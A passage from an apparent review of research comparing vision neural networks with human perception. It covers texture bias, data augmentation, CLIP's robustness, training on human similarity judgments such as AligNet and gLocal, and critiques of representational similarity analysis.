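Other experiments keep the classes and alter the photographs. The best known test whether a network recognises objects by shape or texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The equivalent figure was 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, 17.2 percent for VGG-16 and 42.9 percent for AlexNet.

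A possible explanation is that networks can classify ImageNet pictures without learning shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with BagNets, networks that see only small patches of a picture and cannot combine them into an overall outline. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the correct class in its five best guesses for 70.0 percent of pictures. If patches of fur or metal are enough to identify most objects, training does little to make a network use anything else.

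The researchers trained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, whose pictures have the textures of paintings. The network's design, the classes and the objects in the photographs stayed the same. The patch-based BagNet had the correct class among its five guesses for only 10.0 percent of these pictures, so local texture was of little use for classifying them. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 chose shape over texture in 81 percent of cases, up from 22 percent.

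This is strong evidence that the pictures affect which features a network uses, because the change was large and much else was held constant. However, stylized pictures are even less like what people normally see than ImageNet's photographs are, so the experiment does not show that more natural pictures would have the same effect. The network trained only on stylized pictures was also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, classifying 60.2 percent correctly, compared with 76.1 percent for the standard network.

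### What augmentation does to the same photographs

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, obtained a similar change without paintings. They varied the data augmentation but kept ImageNet's photographs, its labels and the ResNet-50 design.

Standard training shows a network a random part of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8 percent of it. A crop that small might contain nothing but an elephant's flank, yet its label is still an elephant. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this teaches texture. When they always used the centre of the photograph instead, the share of shape choices rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent. They then returned to random crops and added other changes one after another:

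| Training, with changes added cumulatively | Shape choices | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops covering at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations to 75% of the pictures instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training for three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

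The final network preferred shape, though still much less strongly than people do. The percentages exclude pictures for which a network named neither object. Across all pictures, the final network named the shape 38.3 percent of the time and the texture 23.3 percent, so it named neither more than a third of the time.

Hermann and colleagues chose these alterations because they resemble ordinary experience. Most photographs in large datasets show well-lit scenes, while people also see objects in dim light, out of focus and under lamps of different colours. The results support the claim that ImageNet's photographs are too uniform. They also make it harder to separate the effects of the dataset from those of the training method, because augmentation can give two networks trained on the same files quite different pictures to learn from. Attributing a network's behaviour to its dataset therefore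 requires checking how augmentation changed the images.

The study also tested whether the labels cause the preference for texture. To tell apart dog breeds with similar outlines, a network has to use the texture of their coats, so ImageNet's classes might reward attention to texture. If so, networks trained without labels should rely on texture less. ResNet-50 chose the shape 21.9 percent of the time after training with labels, 32.3 percent after learning to tell how far a picture had been rotated, and 14.4 percent after learning to recognise altered copies of the same picture. SimCLR reached 37.0 percent, but a network trained with labels and SimCLR's augmentation reached 40.4 percent. Augmentation therefore explains SimCLR's advantage better than the absence of labels does. Even the networks trained without labels needed them at the end, because Hermann and colleagues had to train the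 final layers on ImageNet's classes before any network could name an object.

Ahn and colleagues nevertheless found that labels can matter. A network they trained first on broad names and then on everyday ones chose the shape in 59 percent of cases, significantly more often than networks trained on the same photographs with only one kind of name. Labels and images can apparently both change which features a network uses, and the size of each effect depends on the rest of the training.

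Much as with similarity judgments, a network biased toward texture can still contain information about shape that its ordinary outputs do not reflect. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a network's last convolutional layer to identify either the shape or the texture of pictures in which the two conflicted. For AlexNet, the classifiers identified the shape in 77.9 percent of cases and the texture in 65.6 percent. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2 and 80.9 percent. Guessing would be correct 6.25 percent of the time.

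### Is it really texture?

The conflicting pictures may exaggerate the difference between people and networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the borrowed texture often includes colours and small pieces of outline. It also fills the background, so it takes up much more of the picture than the object's shape does. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on small silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

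Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by weakening one kind of information at a time. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut a photograph into squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid destroys an object's overall shape but leaves many of its parts intact, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts. Twenty people and a range of networks named the objects in the altered photographs.

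A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its original accuracy on images without texture and 83 percent on images without overall shape. When the finer grid broke up the parts, it kept only 28 percent, compared with 76 percent for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62 percent on the finer grid, so the weakness does not come from the network's design.

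Shuffling creates dozens of artificial edges that never occur in ordinary photographs, so a network may fail because of the edges rather than the lost parts. Geirhos and colleagues showed which cues networks favor in unusual pictures, while Burgert and colleagues come closer to measuring which ones networks depend on in ordinary pictures. These can differ, because a network might classify an image by its texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still do well without texture when the shape remains. In both studies, standard ImageNet networks differed from people in the information they used, and changes in training reduced the difference.

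In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) applied strict statistical tests to published methods for reducing texture bias and found that some had no significant effect. Training with some of these methods was also unstable, so a result from one network may not hold for another. This is a reason to give more weight to experiments that repeat the training, as Mehrer and colleagues did ten times per condition.

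These studies concern how a network assigns a picture to a category, not which objects it treats as similar. Greater reliance on shape should therefore not be taken as evidence that a network's similarity judgments are closer to people's unless researchers measure both.

### The source of CLIP's robustness

For ordinary ImageNet networks, accuracy on the original test set closely predicts accuracy on a new one with different photographs, such as ImageNetV2. CLIP does better on new test sets than its accuracy on the original would predict. Its training images, captions and training objective are all possible reasons.

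Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the explanations for CLIP's robustness separately. Robustness changed substantially when they replaced ImageNet's images with images from the Flickr collection YFCC. They concluded that the choice of training images accounts for most of CLIP's robustness, and that the size of the training set, the use of language and the contrastive objective contribute little or nothing. In their view, captions matter mainly because they make it easy to assemble a large and varied collection of images.

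The experiment supports the idea that ImageNet's photographs are too narrow a sample. It also fits Shirali and Hardt's finding that ImageNet shows less variety within each class than web images do. But "the choice of training images" covers every difference between collections, including the subjects, photographers and selection rules, and the experiment does not show which of these a better dataset should change.

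*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) discusses the work by Fang and colleagues but still calls the source of CLIP's robustness an open question.

Robustness also differs from agreement with people. In Demircan and colleagues' comparison, networks trained on images with captions predicted human choices better than networks trained on the same images without captions. Images could therefore explain most of CLIP's robustness while captions still contribute to its human-like similarities.

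### Seeing what a child sees

None of these collections resembles what a person sees from day to day. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that neither the images nor the mix of categories in their own dataset, ecoset, reflects what infants and adults see from their own viewpoint. Photographers choose an object and centre it, while a child might see a mug half hidden behind a cereal box, then the ceiling, then the same mug again.

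Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on video from a camera that one young child wore on their head, combined with the words spoken around the child. The network learned to connect some of those words with the objects they name. Orhan and Lake trained networks on video from children's head cameras without labels. These experiments address the original complaint about ImageNet more directly than ecoset does, because they replace the photographer's choices as well as the list of classes.

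Training on home video instead of ImageNet changes several things at once. ImageNet shows many different mugs, mostly once each, while a home video shows the same few mugs repeatedly from different sides. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a million frames contain far less variety than a million photographs. The video also has no fixed set of classes, and the speakers name only some of what is in view.

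To isolate the effect of the images, researchers would need to train two networks of the same design without labels, one on video frames and the other on the same number of ImageNet photographs, and compare both with the same human similarity judgments. If the video network matched those judgments better, that would be good evidence that unrepresentative photographs push models away from human concepts. A worse match would be harder to interpret, because one child's home contains only a fraction of the 1,854 THINGS concepts, and the child learns about objects by touching, dropping and chewing them as well as by looking.

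## Training models on human judgments

Training a model on people's answers to questions about a set of pictures is a direct way to make its categories more human. Improving the photographs and classes is less direct. If the process that produced ImageNet left out part of how people organise objects, training on those answers should restore some of it.

### Reweighting features to fit similarity ratings

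Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, tried this without retraining a network at all. They gathered six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how similar the two pictures in each pair were, from 0 to 10. With ten ratings for every pair within a set, this came to 428,400 ratings. The researchers then gave each feature of an ImageNet classifier a weight and computed the similarity of images i and j as

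s(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

where fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for image i. If every weight is 1, this is the network's own similarity. They chose the weights that minimised

Σ (human rating − s(i, j))² + λ Σₖ wₖ²

The second term keeps the weights small. VGG, the network that matched people best, has 4,096 features, which without this term could easily fit accidental patterns in the 7,140 pairs of a set. The weights can only make an existing feature count for more or less, whereas the matrix in the 2022 linear transformation can combine features.

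The table gives the share of variation in the human ratings that VGG's similarities explained (R²). The fitting excluded the "new pairs" but could have included their photographs in other pairs. It excluded the "new photographs" entirely.

| Set | Reliability of the ratings | Original features | Reweighted, new photographs | Reweighted, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
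| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

On new pairs, reweighting raised the average from 0.37 to 0.68, close to the reliability of the ratings. On new photographs the average was only 0.49, so more than half the gain depended on fitting the weights to the same pictures.

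The weights also transferred badly from one kind of object to another. Weights fitted to animals explained 2 percent of the variation for furniture, while the original features explained 19 percent. But fitting all six sets together doubled the explained variation from 30 to 60 percent. Peterson and colleagues report similar success when they left one set out of the fitting. However, their score for leaving out fruits, 0.63, is higher than the 0.53 they obtained with weights fitted to fruits, which makes this test hard to interpret.

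A second experiment gives better evidence that the weights generalize. A clustering algorithm divided new photographs into two, three or four groups, using either the original or the reweighted similarities. The 2,880 participants learned the groups by trial and error, and they learned the reweighted groups more easily. Reweighting made the groups harder to learn when older, hand-designed image features replaced the network's. It therefore seems to help only when the features already contain the right information, as those of an ImageNet classifier largely did.

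### Labels that record disagreement

ImageNet's creators collected several votes on each picture and then discarded them, keeping a single label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, trained networks on the full spread of people's answers. They used the half a million judgments of CIFAR-10 pictures that later served to compare prototype and exemplar models. For an image x, the loss is the cross-entropy between the answers of people and those of the model:

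loss = −Σ p_people(c | x) log p_model(c | x)

where the sum runs over the ten categories c. Suppose 60 percent of people call a blurry picture a cat and 40 percent call it a dog. One network gives *cat* a probability of 0.6 and *dog* 0.4, while another gives *cat* 0.6, *truck* 0.39 and *dog* 0.01. If the label is simply *cat*, both networks have a loss of 0.51. With the human answers as the label, the losses are 0.67 and 2.15, so training now penalises the second network for its odd alternative.

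Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on the same pictures, once with human answers and once with single labels, then tested them on pictures increasingly unlike the training set. On other CIFAR-10 pictures, training on human answers raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent. On ImageNet pictures of related but different things, such as zebras for *horse*, it raised accuracy from 49.4 to 51.4 percent. Average cross-entropy on these pictures fell from 2.9 to 1.8, mainly because the networks were much less confident when they were wrong. The networks trained on human answers also matched people's second most common answer about 5 percent more often.

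The gains in accuracy are small. The drop in cross-entropy is larger, but almost any softening of the labels discourages overconfidence, so some of the drop might not come from the human judgments. Peterson and colleagues compared human answers with other ways of softening labels and concluded that the pattern of human answers itself mattered. They also report that networks trained on human answers were better at resisting adversarial attacks, which are tiny, deliberate changes to an image that cause a network to misclassify it.

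The method would be hard to apply to ImageNet. At about 50 judgments per image, the training set would need about 64 million judgments, and annotators would first need a shortened list of classes for each image. ImageNet's original votes could not replace these judgments, because each vote was only on whether an image matched one proposed label.

### Protecting an image's neighbours

The THINGS triplets are a cheaper source of human judgments, since a few million answers cover 1,854 kinds of object. But fitting a network to them can damage the local structure of its representations (which images lie closest to each other).

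Suppose one feature of a network separates whippets from greyhounds. A random THINGS triplet almost never depends on this difference, so the fitting procedure can shrink the feature to zero without making more errors. The penalty in the 2022 transformation, λ‖W‖², made this more likely by pulling every weight towards zero. The network would then match human judgments about dogs, tables and candelabras more closely, but could no longer tell the two breeds apart.

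Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, proposed a transformation called gLocal, which fits the global structure to people while protecting the local structure. In outline, it minimises

(1 − α) × (misfit to human choices) + α × (change in neighbours) + λ‖W − cI‖²

The second term uses a separate set of photographs. For each one, it compares the similarities to the other photographs before and after the transformation, giving the most weight to near neighbours. In the last term, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a representation unchanged, and c is the average of the entries on W's diagonal. Multiplying a representation by c does not affect its cosine similarities, so this penalty pulls W towards preserving the similarities, whereas the earlier penalty pulled it towards zero.

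The transformation without the neighbour term agreed slightly better with people, but gLocal did better on practical tasks, such as learning new classes from a few examples. gLocal therefore avoids much of the damage from naive fitting while losing only a little agreement.

### From THINGS to ten million generated judgments

Linear transformations leave the network itself unchanged. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) retrained whole networks with a method called AligNet. In the preprint of the same title (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), retraining directly on the THINGS answers usually made a network worse at learning ImageNet classes from one example each. Networks retrained this way also agreed less with people on THINGS itself than AligNet networks did, apparently because they overfitted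 to the small set of pictures. AligNet therefore uses the human answers to train a teacher model, which is then used to generate judgments for a much larger set of images.

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a model trained on images and text from the web that represents each image as 1,152 numbers. The researchers adjusted these representations with a linear transformation, W, and a constant shift. Each THINGS answer records only which object somebody picked, so they first used the statistical model VICE to estimate how likely people were to make each of the three possible choices. They then fitted W and the shift to these probabilities, again with a penalty that pulled W towards a multiple of the identity matrix. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, compared with a noise ceiling of about 67 percent.

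The researchers next applied the teacher to ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and sorted its representations into 500 clusters. They formed triplets by drawing two images from one cluster and one from another. If they had drawn all three at random, about 99.7 percent of triplets would have combined three different ImageNet classes, and few would have tested whether a model keeps similar things together. Random triplets consistently led to worse learning from single examples. Triplets based on ImageNet's own classes worked as well as those based on clusters.

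For each of ten million triplets, the teacher's similarities gave a probability p for each of the three pairs. The final step, distillation, trains another network, the student, to reproduce these probabilities. If the student's own probabilities are q, the loss is

loss = Σ p log(p / q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

averaged over triplets. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The second keeps the student's parameters θ close to their starting values θ₀, which protects what the network had already learned.

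Matching the teacher's probabilities is more demanding than picking the same odd one out. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.09, whereas one with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a divergence of 0.59, although both give the highest probability to the same pair as the teacher. The training penalises a student for assigning too high a probability to a choice on which people would disagree.

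The teacher model extends human judgments of 1,854 THINGS pictures to photographs that ImageNet's search engines and annotators selected, so no person judged any of the ten million triplets. Clustering makes up for the rarity of related images in random triplets, but it may not remove ImageNet's excess of dogs. If the clusters were all the same size, about 60 of the 500 would contain dogs.

### Three kinds of triplet

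To test the students, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected a new set of human judgments called Levels. In its coarse triplets, the three images come from three different categories. In its fine triplets, all three come from the same category, and in its class-boundary triplets, two share a category and the third comes from another. The researchers kept data from 473 people and showed each triplet to five of them. The images come from ImageNet, but here the researchers corrected for the many dog breeds by merging the thousand classes into 717 broader ones, with all breeds in a single class, and sampling evenly from those.

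The table shows how often each student agreed with the majority of the five people, before and after AligNet. All the students listed are vision transformers. Random guessing would agree with the majority a third of the time.

| Student and its original training | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet with labels | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet with labels | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
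| DINOv1, ImageNet without labels | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2, larger image collection without labels | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| CapPa, JFT-3B with captions | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
| SigLIP, web images with text | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| One person compared with the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

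The large gains on coarse triplets are consistent with the idea that ordinary training does little to make a network place dogs nearer to fish than to sofas. Before AligNet, the two networks trained on ImageNet's labels scored near chance on these triplets, yet they were among the best at class boundaries, which their training had rewarded.

Several scores in the table exceed those in its last row, which measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. A model can exceed that row by predicting the popular answer, so the higher scores don't show that the students judge images in a more human way than people do. Suppose 70 percent of people would choose one image and the rest another. A random person gives the popular answer 70 percent of the time, while the majority of five people gives it 84 percent of the time, so a model that always gives the popular answer would score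 84 percent.

The gains at finer levels were uneven. On the similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected years earlier, AligNet improved agreement for animals, automobiles and the mixed set, but made no clear difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suggest this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles.

Two general-purpose models that accept pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.0 and 61.3 percent on the coarse triplets. Both scored higher than most of the student models did before AligNet training, but lower than all of them did after it. Both Gemini models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have closed the gap.

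AligNet also brought the student models' uncertainty closer to people's. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, −Σ q log q, which is highest when all three are equal. They used the time people took to answer as a rough measure of human uncertainty. The median was about 2 seconds for class-boundary triplets and more than 3 for the others. On coarse triplets, the correlation between model uncertainty and response time was between −0.01 and 0.18 before AligNet. The article reports correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 afterward, although the supplement describes them as close to 0.4. Response times correlated only moderately with how much people disagreed (0.33 to 0.44), so a much closer match was probably not possible.

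### Few examples and unfamiliar kinds

Naive fitting increased agreement with people but made networks less useful for ordinary tasks. To check whether AligNet had the same drawback, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its representations. With only one labelled example per class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy at classifying cat and dog breeds rose 2.7-fold.

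In another test, the classifier learned a broad class from some of its members and had to recognise others, such as learning *dog* from Dalmatians and then identifying poodles. AligNet helped every network on all four versions of this test. Moving the representations of dogs closer together should have this effect, because an unfamiliar breed will then usually lie near the familiar ones. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models often misclassify but people mostly do not.

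Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, a Google DeepMind article about the work, say that reorganising a model's representations can make it more helpful, robust and reliable. The tests support the claim about robustness for unfamiliar members of a class, but give it less support for damaged pictures and for drawings, where the SigLIP students became slightly worse. For SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, the effect on robustness was negligible or harmful.

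These gains do not all come from human judgments. The teacher is a strong model trained on a vast collection of images and text, so a student could benefit from imitating it even without the human judgments. To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher they had not fitted to THINGS. On the coarse triplets, ViT-B rose from 36.1 to 56.2 percent with this teacher and to 67.7 percent with the fitted one, so about two thirds of its gain did not require the human answers. But DINOv2 fell from 57.4 to 49.4 percent with the unfitted teacher and improved only with the fitted one.

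The preprint attributes most of the improvement in learning from one example to the teacher and to distillation. Fitting the teacher to human judgments added a small but statistically reliable benefit, improving results in 80 of 110 combinations.

The human answers had a clearer effect on which images the student models represented as similar. The researchers compared two versions of ViT-B, one trained with each teacher, and selected the pairs of images within an ImageNet class whose similarity differed most between the two versions. They then asked 49 people to rate how similar the images in each pair were. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the version whose teacher had learned from people, and at −0.12 with those from the other version, which seemed to separate images by style or colour. The instructions favoured this result by telling people to rate the content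 and ignore superficial visual features.

### Judgments about appearance and about image regions

People can also judge similarity by how pictures look. For DreamSim (2023), Fu, Tamir and colleagues used an image generator to make groups of three pictures of the same kind of thing. People saw one picture as a reference and chose which of the other two was more like it. The answers depended on pose, layout and colour as well as content, because all three pictures usually showed the same category. The researchers kept about 20,000 groups on which people agreed and fine-tuned existing networks on them. For a picture that people found nearer to the reference and one they found farther from it, the loss is

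max(0, m − (distance to the farther picture − distance to the nearer picture))

This is zero once the two distances differ by at least the margin m in the right direction.

In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested how training on these judgments affects a network's performance on other tasks. Their networks became better at counting objects, estimating depth, dividing a picture into its parts and finding other pictures of the same object, but worse at some standard classification tasks with natural photographs, including ones that depend on fine distinctions between similar classes. People who compare two pictures of birds by pose and colour may overlook the markings that separate the species, and a network trained on their answers can become less sensitive to those markings.

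AligNet's benefits therefore do not extend to human judgments in general, and a network's gains or losses depend on the question that people answered. AligNet changed scores for agreement with people about small, distorted patches of images by less than two points. A network can apparently become much more human in how it compares kinds of object without becoming more human in how it compares textures.

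Fel and colleagues (2022) used a different kind of judgment in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. In an online game, people had marked the parts of ImageNet photographs that were most useful for recognising the object. The researchers computed a similar map for a network from how strongly each pixel affected its score for the correct class. Among existing networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy relied on regions less like the ones people chose. Training networks with an added penalty for differences between the two maps brought the maps much closer together without reducing accuracy.

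The photographs and class labels were still ImageNet's, so neither had forced the networks to use the wrong regions. The labels didn't specify which regions to use. Using the same regions as people also doesn't ensure that a network matches their similarity judgments. In the comparison by Demircan and colleagues, networks that predicted human choices better tended to match human importance maps less well.

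### Whether the cure reveals the cause

If training on human judgments raises a network's agreement with people, that does not show why the agreement was low before. The network could have lacked structure because of its photographs, its classes, its training objective or its lack of any experience beyond pictures, and human judgments could supply that structure in every case. After AligNet, the student models had nearly the same scores whatever data they were first trained on, so the scores provide almost no information about the original datasets.

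The scores before AligNet are more informative. CapPa and SigLIP were trained on far larger and broader collections than ImageNet-1k, yet they also did poorly on coarse triplets, so ImageNet's peculiarities cannot be the whole explanation. ViT-B and DINOv1 have the same basic design and were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, but DINOv1 was trained without the labels. It scored 16 points higher on coarse triplets and 17 points higher on fine ones. The training procedures differed in other ways too, but the photographs cannot explain this gap.

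Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also trained a ViT-B from scratch on only the AligNet triplets. It matched human judgments on THINGS almost as well as the pretrained students did. ImageNet's photographs are therefore varied enough for a network to learn largely human similarities, given a separate signal for which pictures belong together. Here that signal came from people and from a teacher model with a very large training set, while the broad labels in Mehta and Bonner's experiments supplied some of it without human judgments. The network still needed other training to be generally useful. With one example per ImageNet class, it reached about 27 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for a SigLIP network of the same size.

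To link models' mismatch with human judgments to the dataset, researchers would need to show that networks trained on better-chosen images have less of a mismatch to correct. The closest available comparison uses ecoset, whose classes come from everyday speech. The researchers tested four network designs on the three kinds of Levels triplet, with one version of each design trained on ecoset and one on ImageNet. They conclude that the ecoset versions did worse in most cases, but in their published scores each dataset is ahead in six of the twelve comparisons. On coarse triplets, the ecoset version was ahead for three of the four designs, though no ecoset version scored above 46 percent.

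## What a match with human representations can and cannot show

AligNet brought very different networks to nearly the same level of agreement with people. An agreement score describes how a network arranges a particular set of pictures. Researchers usually want to conclude more from it, such as that the network recognises dogs by the same features that people use, or that it will treat an unfamiliar animal as a person would.

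### The same similarities from different features

Suppose someone photographs a dog, a horse and a sheep on grass, and a chair, a lamp and a mug indoors. People group the six pictures by subject, into animals and household objects. A model that represents only the background puts the animals at (1, 0), for grass, and the household objects at (0, 1), for a room. Six pictures form 20 triplets, and 18 of these mix animals with household objects. In all 18, the model picks the same odd one out as people do. Its RSA score is also high, as it was for the model that distinguished only animals from vehicles.

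If the photographer moves the dog onto a carpet and the chair onto the lawn, the unchanged model groups the dog with the lamp and the mug, and the chair with the horse and the sheep. It agrees with people on 4 of the same 18 triplets, disagrees on 12 and has no basis for a choice on the other 2. The original photographs could not show whether the model had a concept of animals or a concept of lawns, because animals and lawns always appeared together.

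Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call the false agreement a mimic effect and the dependence on the choice of pictures a modulation effect. In their simplest demonstration, one system compares objects by the distance between them in a two-dimensional space of features, and another compares them by angle. With invented numbers, birds might lie near (5, 1), bicycles near (1, 5), dogs near (1, 1) and aeroplanes near (5, 5). Birds are then about 5.7 units from bicycles, and dogs are equally far from aeroplanes. But dogs and aeroplanes lie in the same direction, so the cosine between them is 1, compared with 0.38 between birds and bicycles. A test with only birds and bicycles would make the systems look alike, because both separate those categories, but a test with dogs and aeroplanes would show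 the difference.

Dujmović and colleagues then trained several copies of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They trained one on ordinary pictures and the others on pictures with one added pixel whose position indicated the class. The networks trained with the added pixel relied on it so completely that they performed near chance without it. In one version, the researchers placed the pixels close together for classes that the ordinary network represented as similar. The RSA score between the network trained on these pictures and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. Other arrangements of the pixels gave much lower scores.

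The method also worked with brain recordings. A network that used only a small added patch matched recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex as well as a network that had learned from ImageNet and the pictures the monkeys saw. The researchers had placed the patches to copy the similarities in the monkeys' recordings. An accidental cue in a photograph would not do that, so in a further experiment they used only a simple hierarchy. They placed the pixels for animate things close together and, within that group, the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. This was enough to match human brain scans as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. Many properties of real photographs could follow a similar hierarchy, since cats and dogs are more alike in colour, texture and outline than either is like a ship.

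These experiments show that a high RSA score is weak evidence of shared features, but they do not show that ordinary networks get their scores by using such cues. The networks that relied on particular pixels scored well only when the test pictures contained those pixels. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that someone would still have to find the real confounding feature, and they do not reject RSA. The earlier comparison of VGG-16 with people on THINGS comes closer to providing evidence from ordinary photographs, since the model and people often made the same choice for different reasons.

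A low RSA score can also mislead, because it may hide shared abilities. The gains from linear transformations suggest this, and so does *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which compares small networks that learned to compute two features of varying difficulty. Ideally, networks that compute the same two features would have the most similar representations. But some features take up more of a representation than others, so the RSA score can depend mostly on those and misrepresent what the networks compute.

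### Prediction and controlled experiments

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues more broadly against describing deep networks as the best models of biological vision. Much of the evidence for that description is that networks predict human errors or brain activity well on a collection of pictures. The article contrasts such studies with controlled experiments, in which researchers change one property of a picture to test a hypothesis about what people or networks use. Swapping the backgrounds of the dog and the chair is a controlled experiment, but adding another thousand photographs of animals on grass is not, however well the model predicts people's answers to them.

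The journal published the article with commentaries. Schrimpf and his co-authors objected that the critics disputed the leading models without offering alternatives and avoided the public benchmarks that compare models with brains and behaviour. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, argued that networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so the failure of one network does not refute the approach. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argued that the capacity of networks lets researchers study human cognition as a whole without neglecting individual psychological findings.

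Two other commentaries address datasets more directly. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, called for better training data and better learning algorithms. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agreed that networks often fail to capture known constraints on human perception. They recommended using pictures and tasks closer to the problems that biological vision evolved to solve, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions.

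In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reply that they never proposed abandoning networks. They also point to older models that explain some findings about human vision better than current networks do, although these models cannot process photographs. Their main complaint, which seems justified, is that few commentators addressed the problem of confounds. A network can be the best available predictor of human judgments and still use different features from those people use, so the lack of a better model does not answer the background example.

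One reply, by Love and Mok, tried to go beyond correlation by citing Sexton and Love (2022), who replaced the activity in a layer of a network with a transformed recording of brain activity for the same picture. The network still recognised objects at above-chance rates, which suggests that the brain signals carry information in a form the network can use. But Bowers and colleagues note that accuracy fell from about 80 percent to below 10 in one experiment and from about 58 percent to below 2 in the other. They add that even a successful substitution would not rule out a confound, because a transformation could map the brain's representation of shape onto the network's representation of texture.

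Controlled experiments can also provide evidence that networks resemble human vision. Bowers and colleagues cite Storrs and colleagues (2021), who found that networks trained without labels reproduced some human illusions about how glossy a surface is, while networks trained with labels did not. A shared illusion is better evidence of a shared process than a shared correct answer is, because fewer processes are likely to produce the illusion. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend keeping RSA but combining it with theoretically motivated changes to the pictures.

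### Similar in what respect?

Even a model that uses the right features may give them the wrong weight for a particular question. *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued in 1972 that similarity has no single definition because things can be alike in many ways. The psychologist Amos Tversky added in 1977 that people's judgments of similarity depend on context and can be asymmetric, so that A seems more like B than B seems like A. Cosine similarity cannot reproduce this asymmetry because it gives the same value when the two representations are swapped.

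Even symmetric comparisons can depend on context. Suppose a model represents a dog as (1, 0), a canoe as (0, 1) and a horse-drawn cart as (1, 1), where the first number measures how much animal a picture contains and the second how much vehicle. The cart has a cosine of 0.71 with both the dog and the canoe. Someone thinking about animals will pick the canoe as the odd one out, and someone thinking about transport will pick the dog. No fixed set of numbers can give both answers. Doubling the first number in each pair changes the cart's cosines to 0.89 with the dog and 0.45 with the canoe, and doubling the second number instead does the reverse. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances in a space can predict human judgments very well if the dimensions' weights change with context in this way.

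Born and colleagues built a model that makes such changes itself. It computes the similarity of images i and j in the context of a third image c as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

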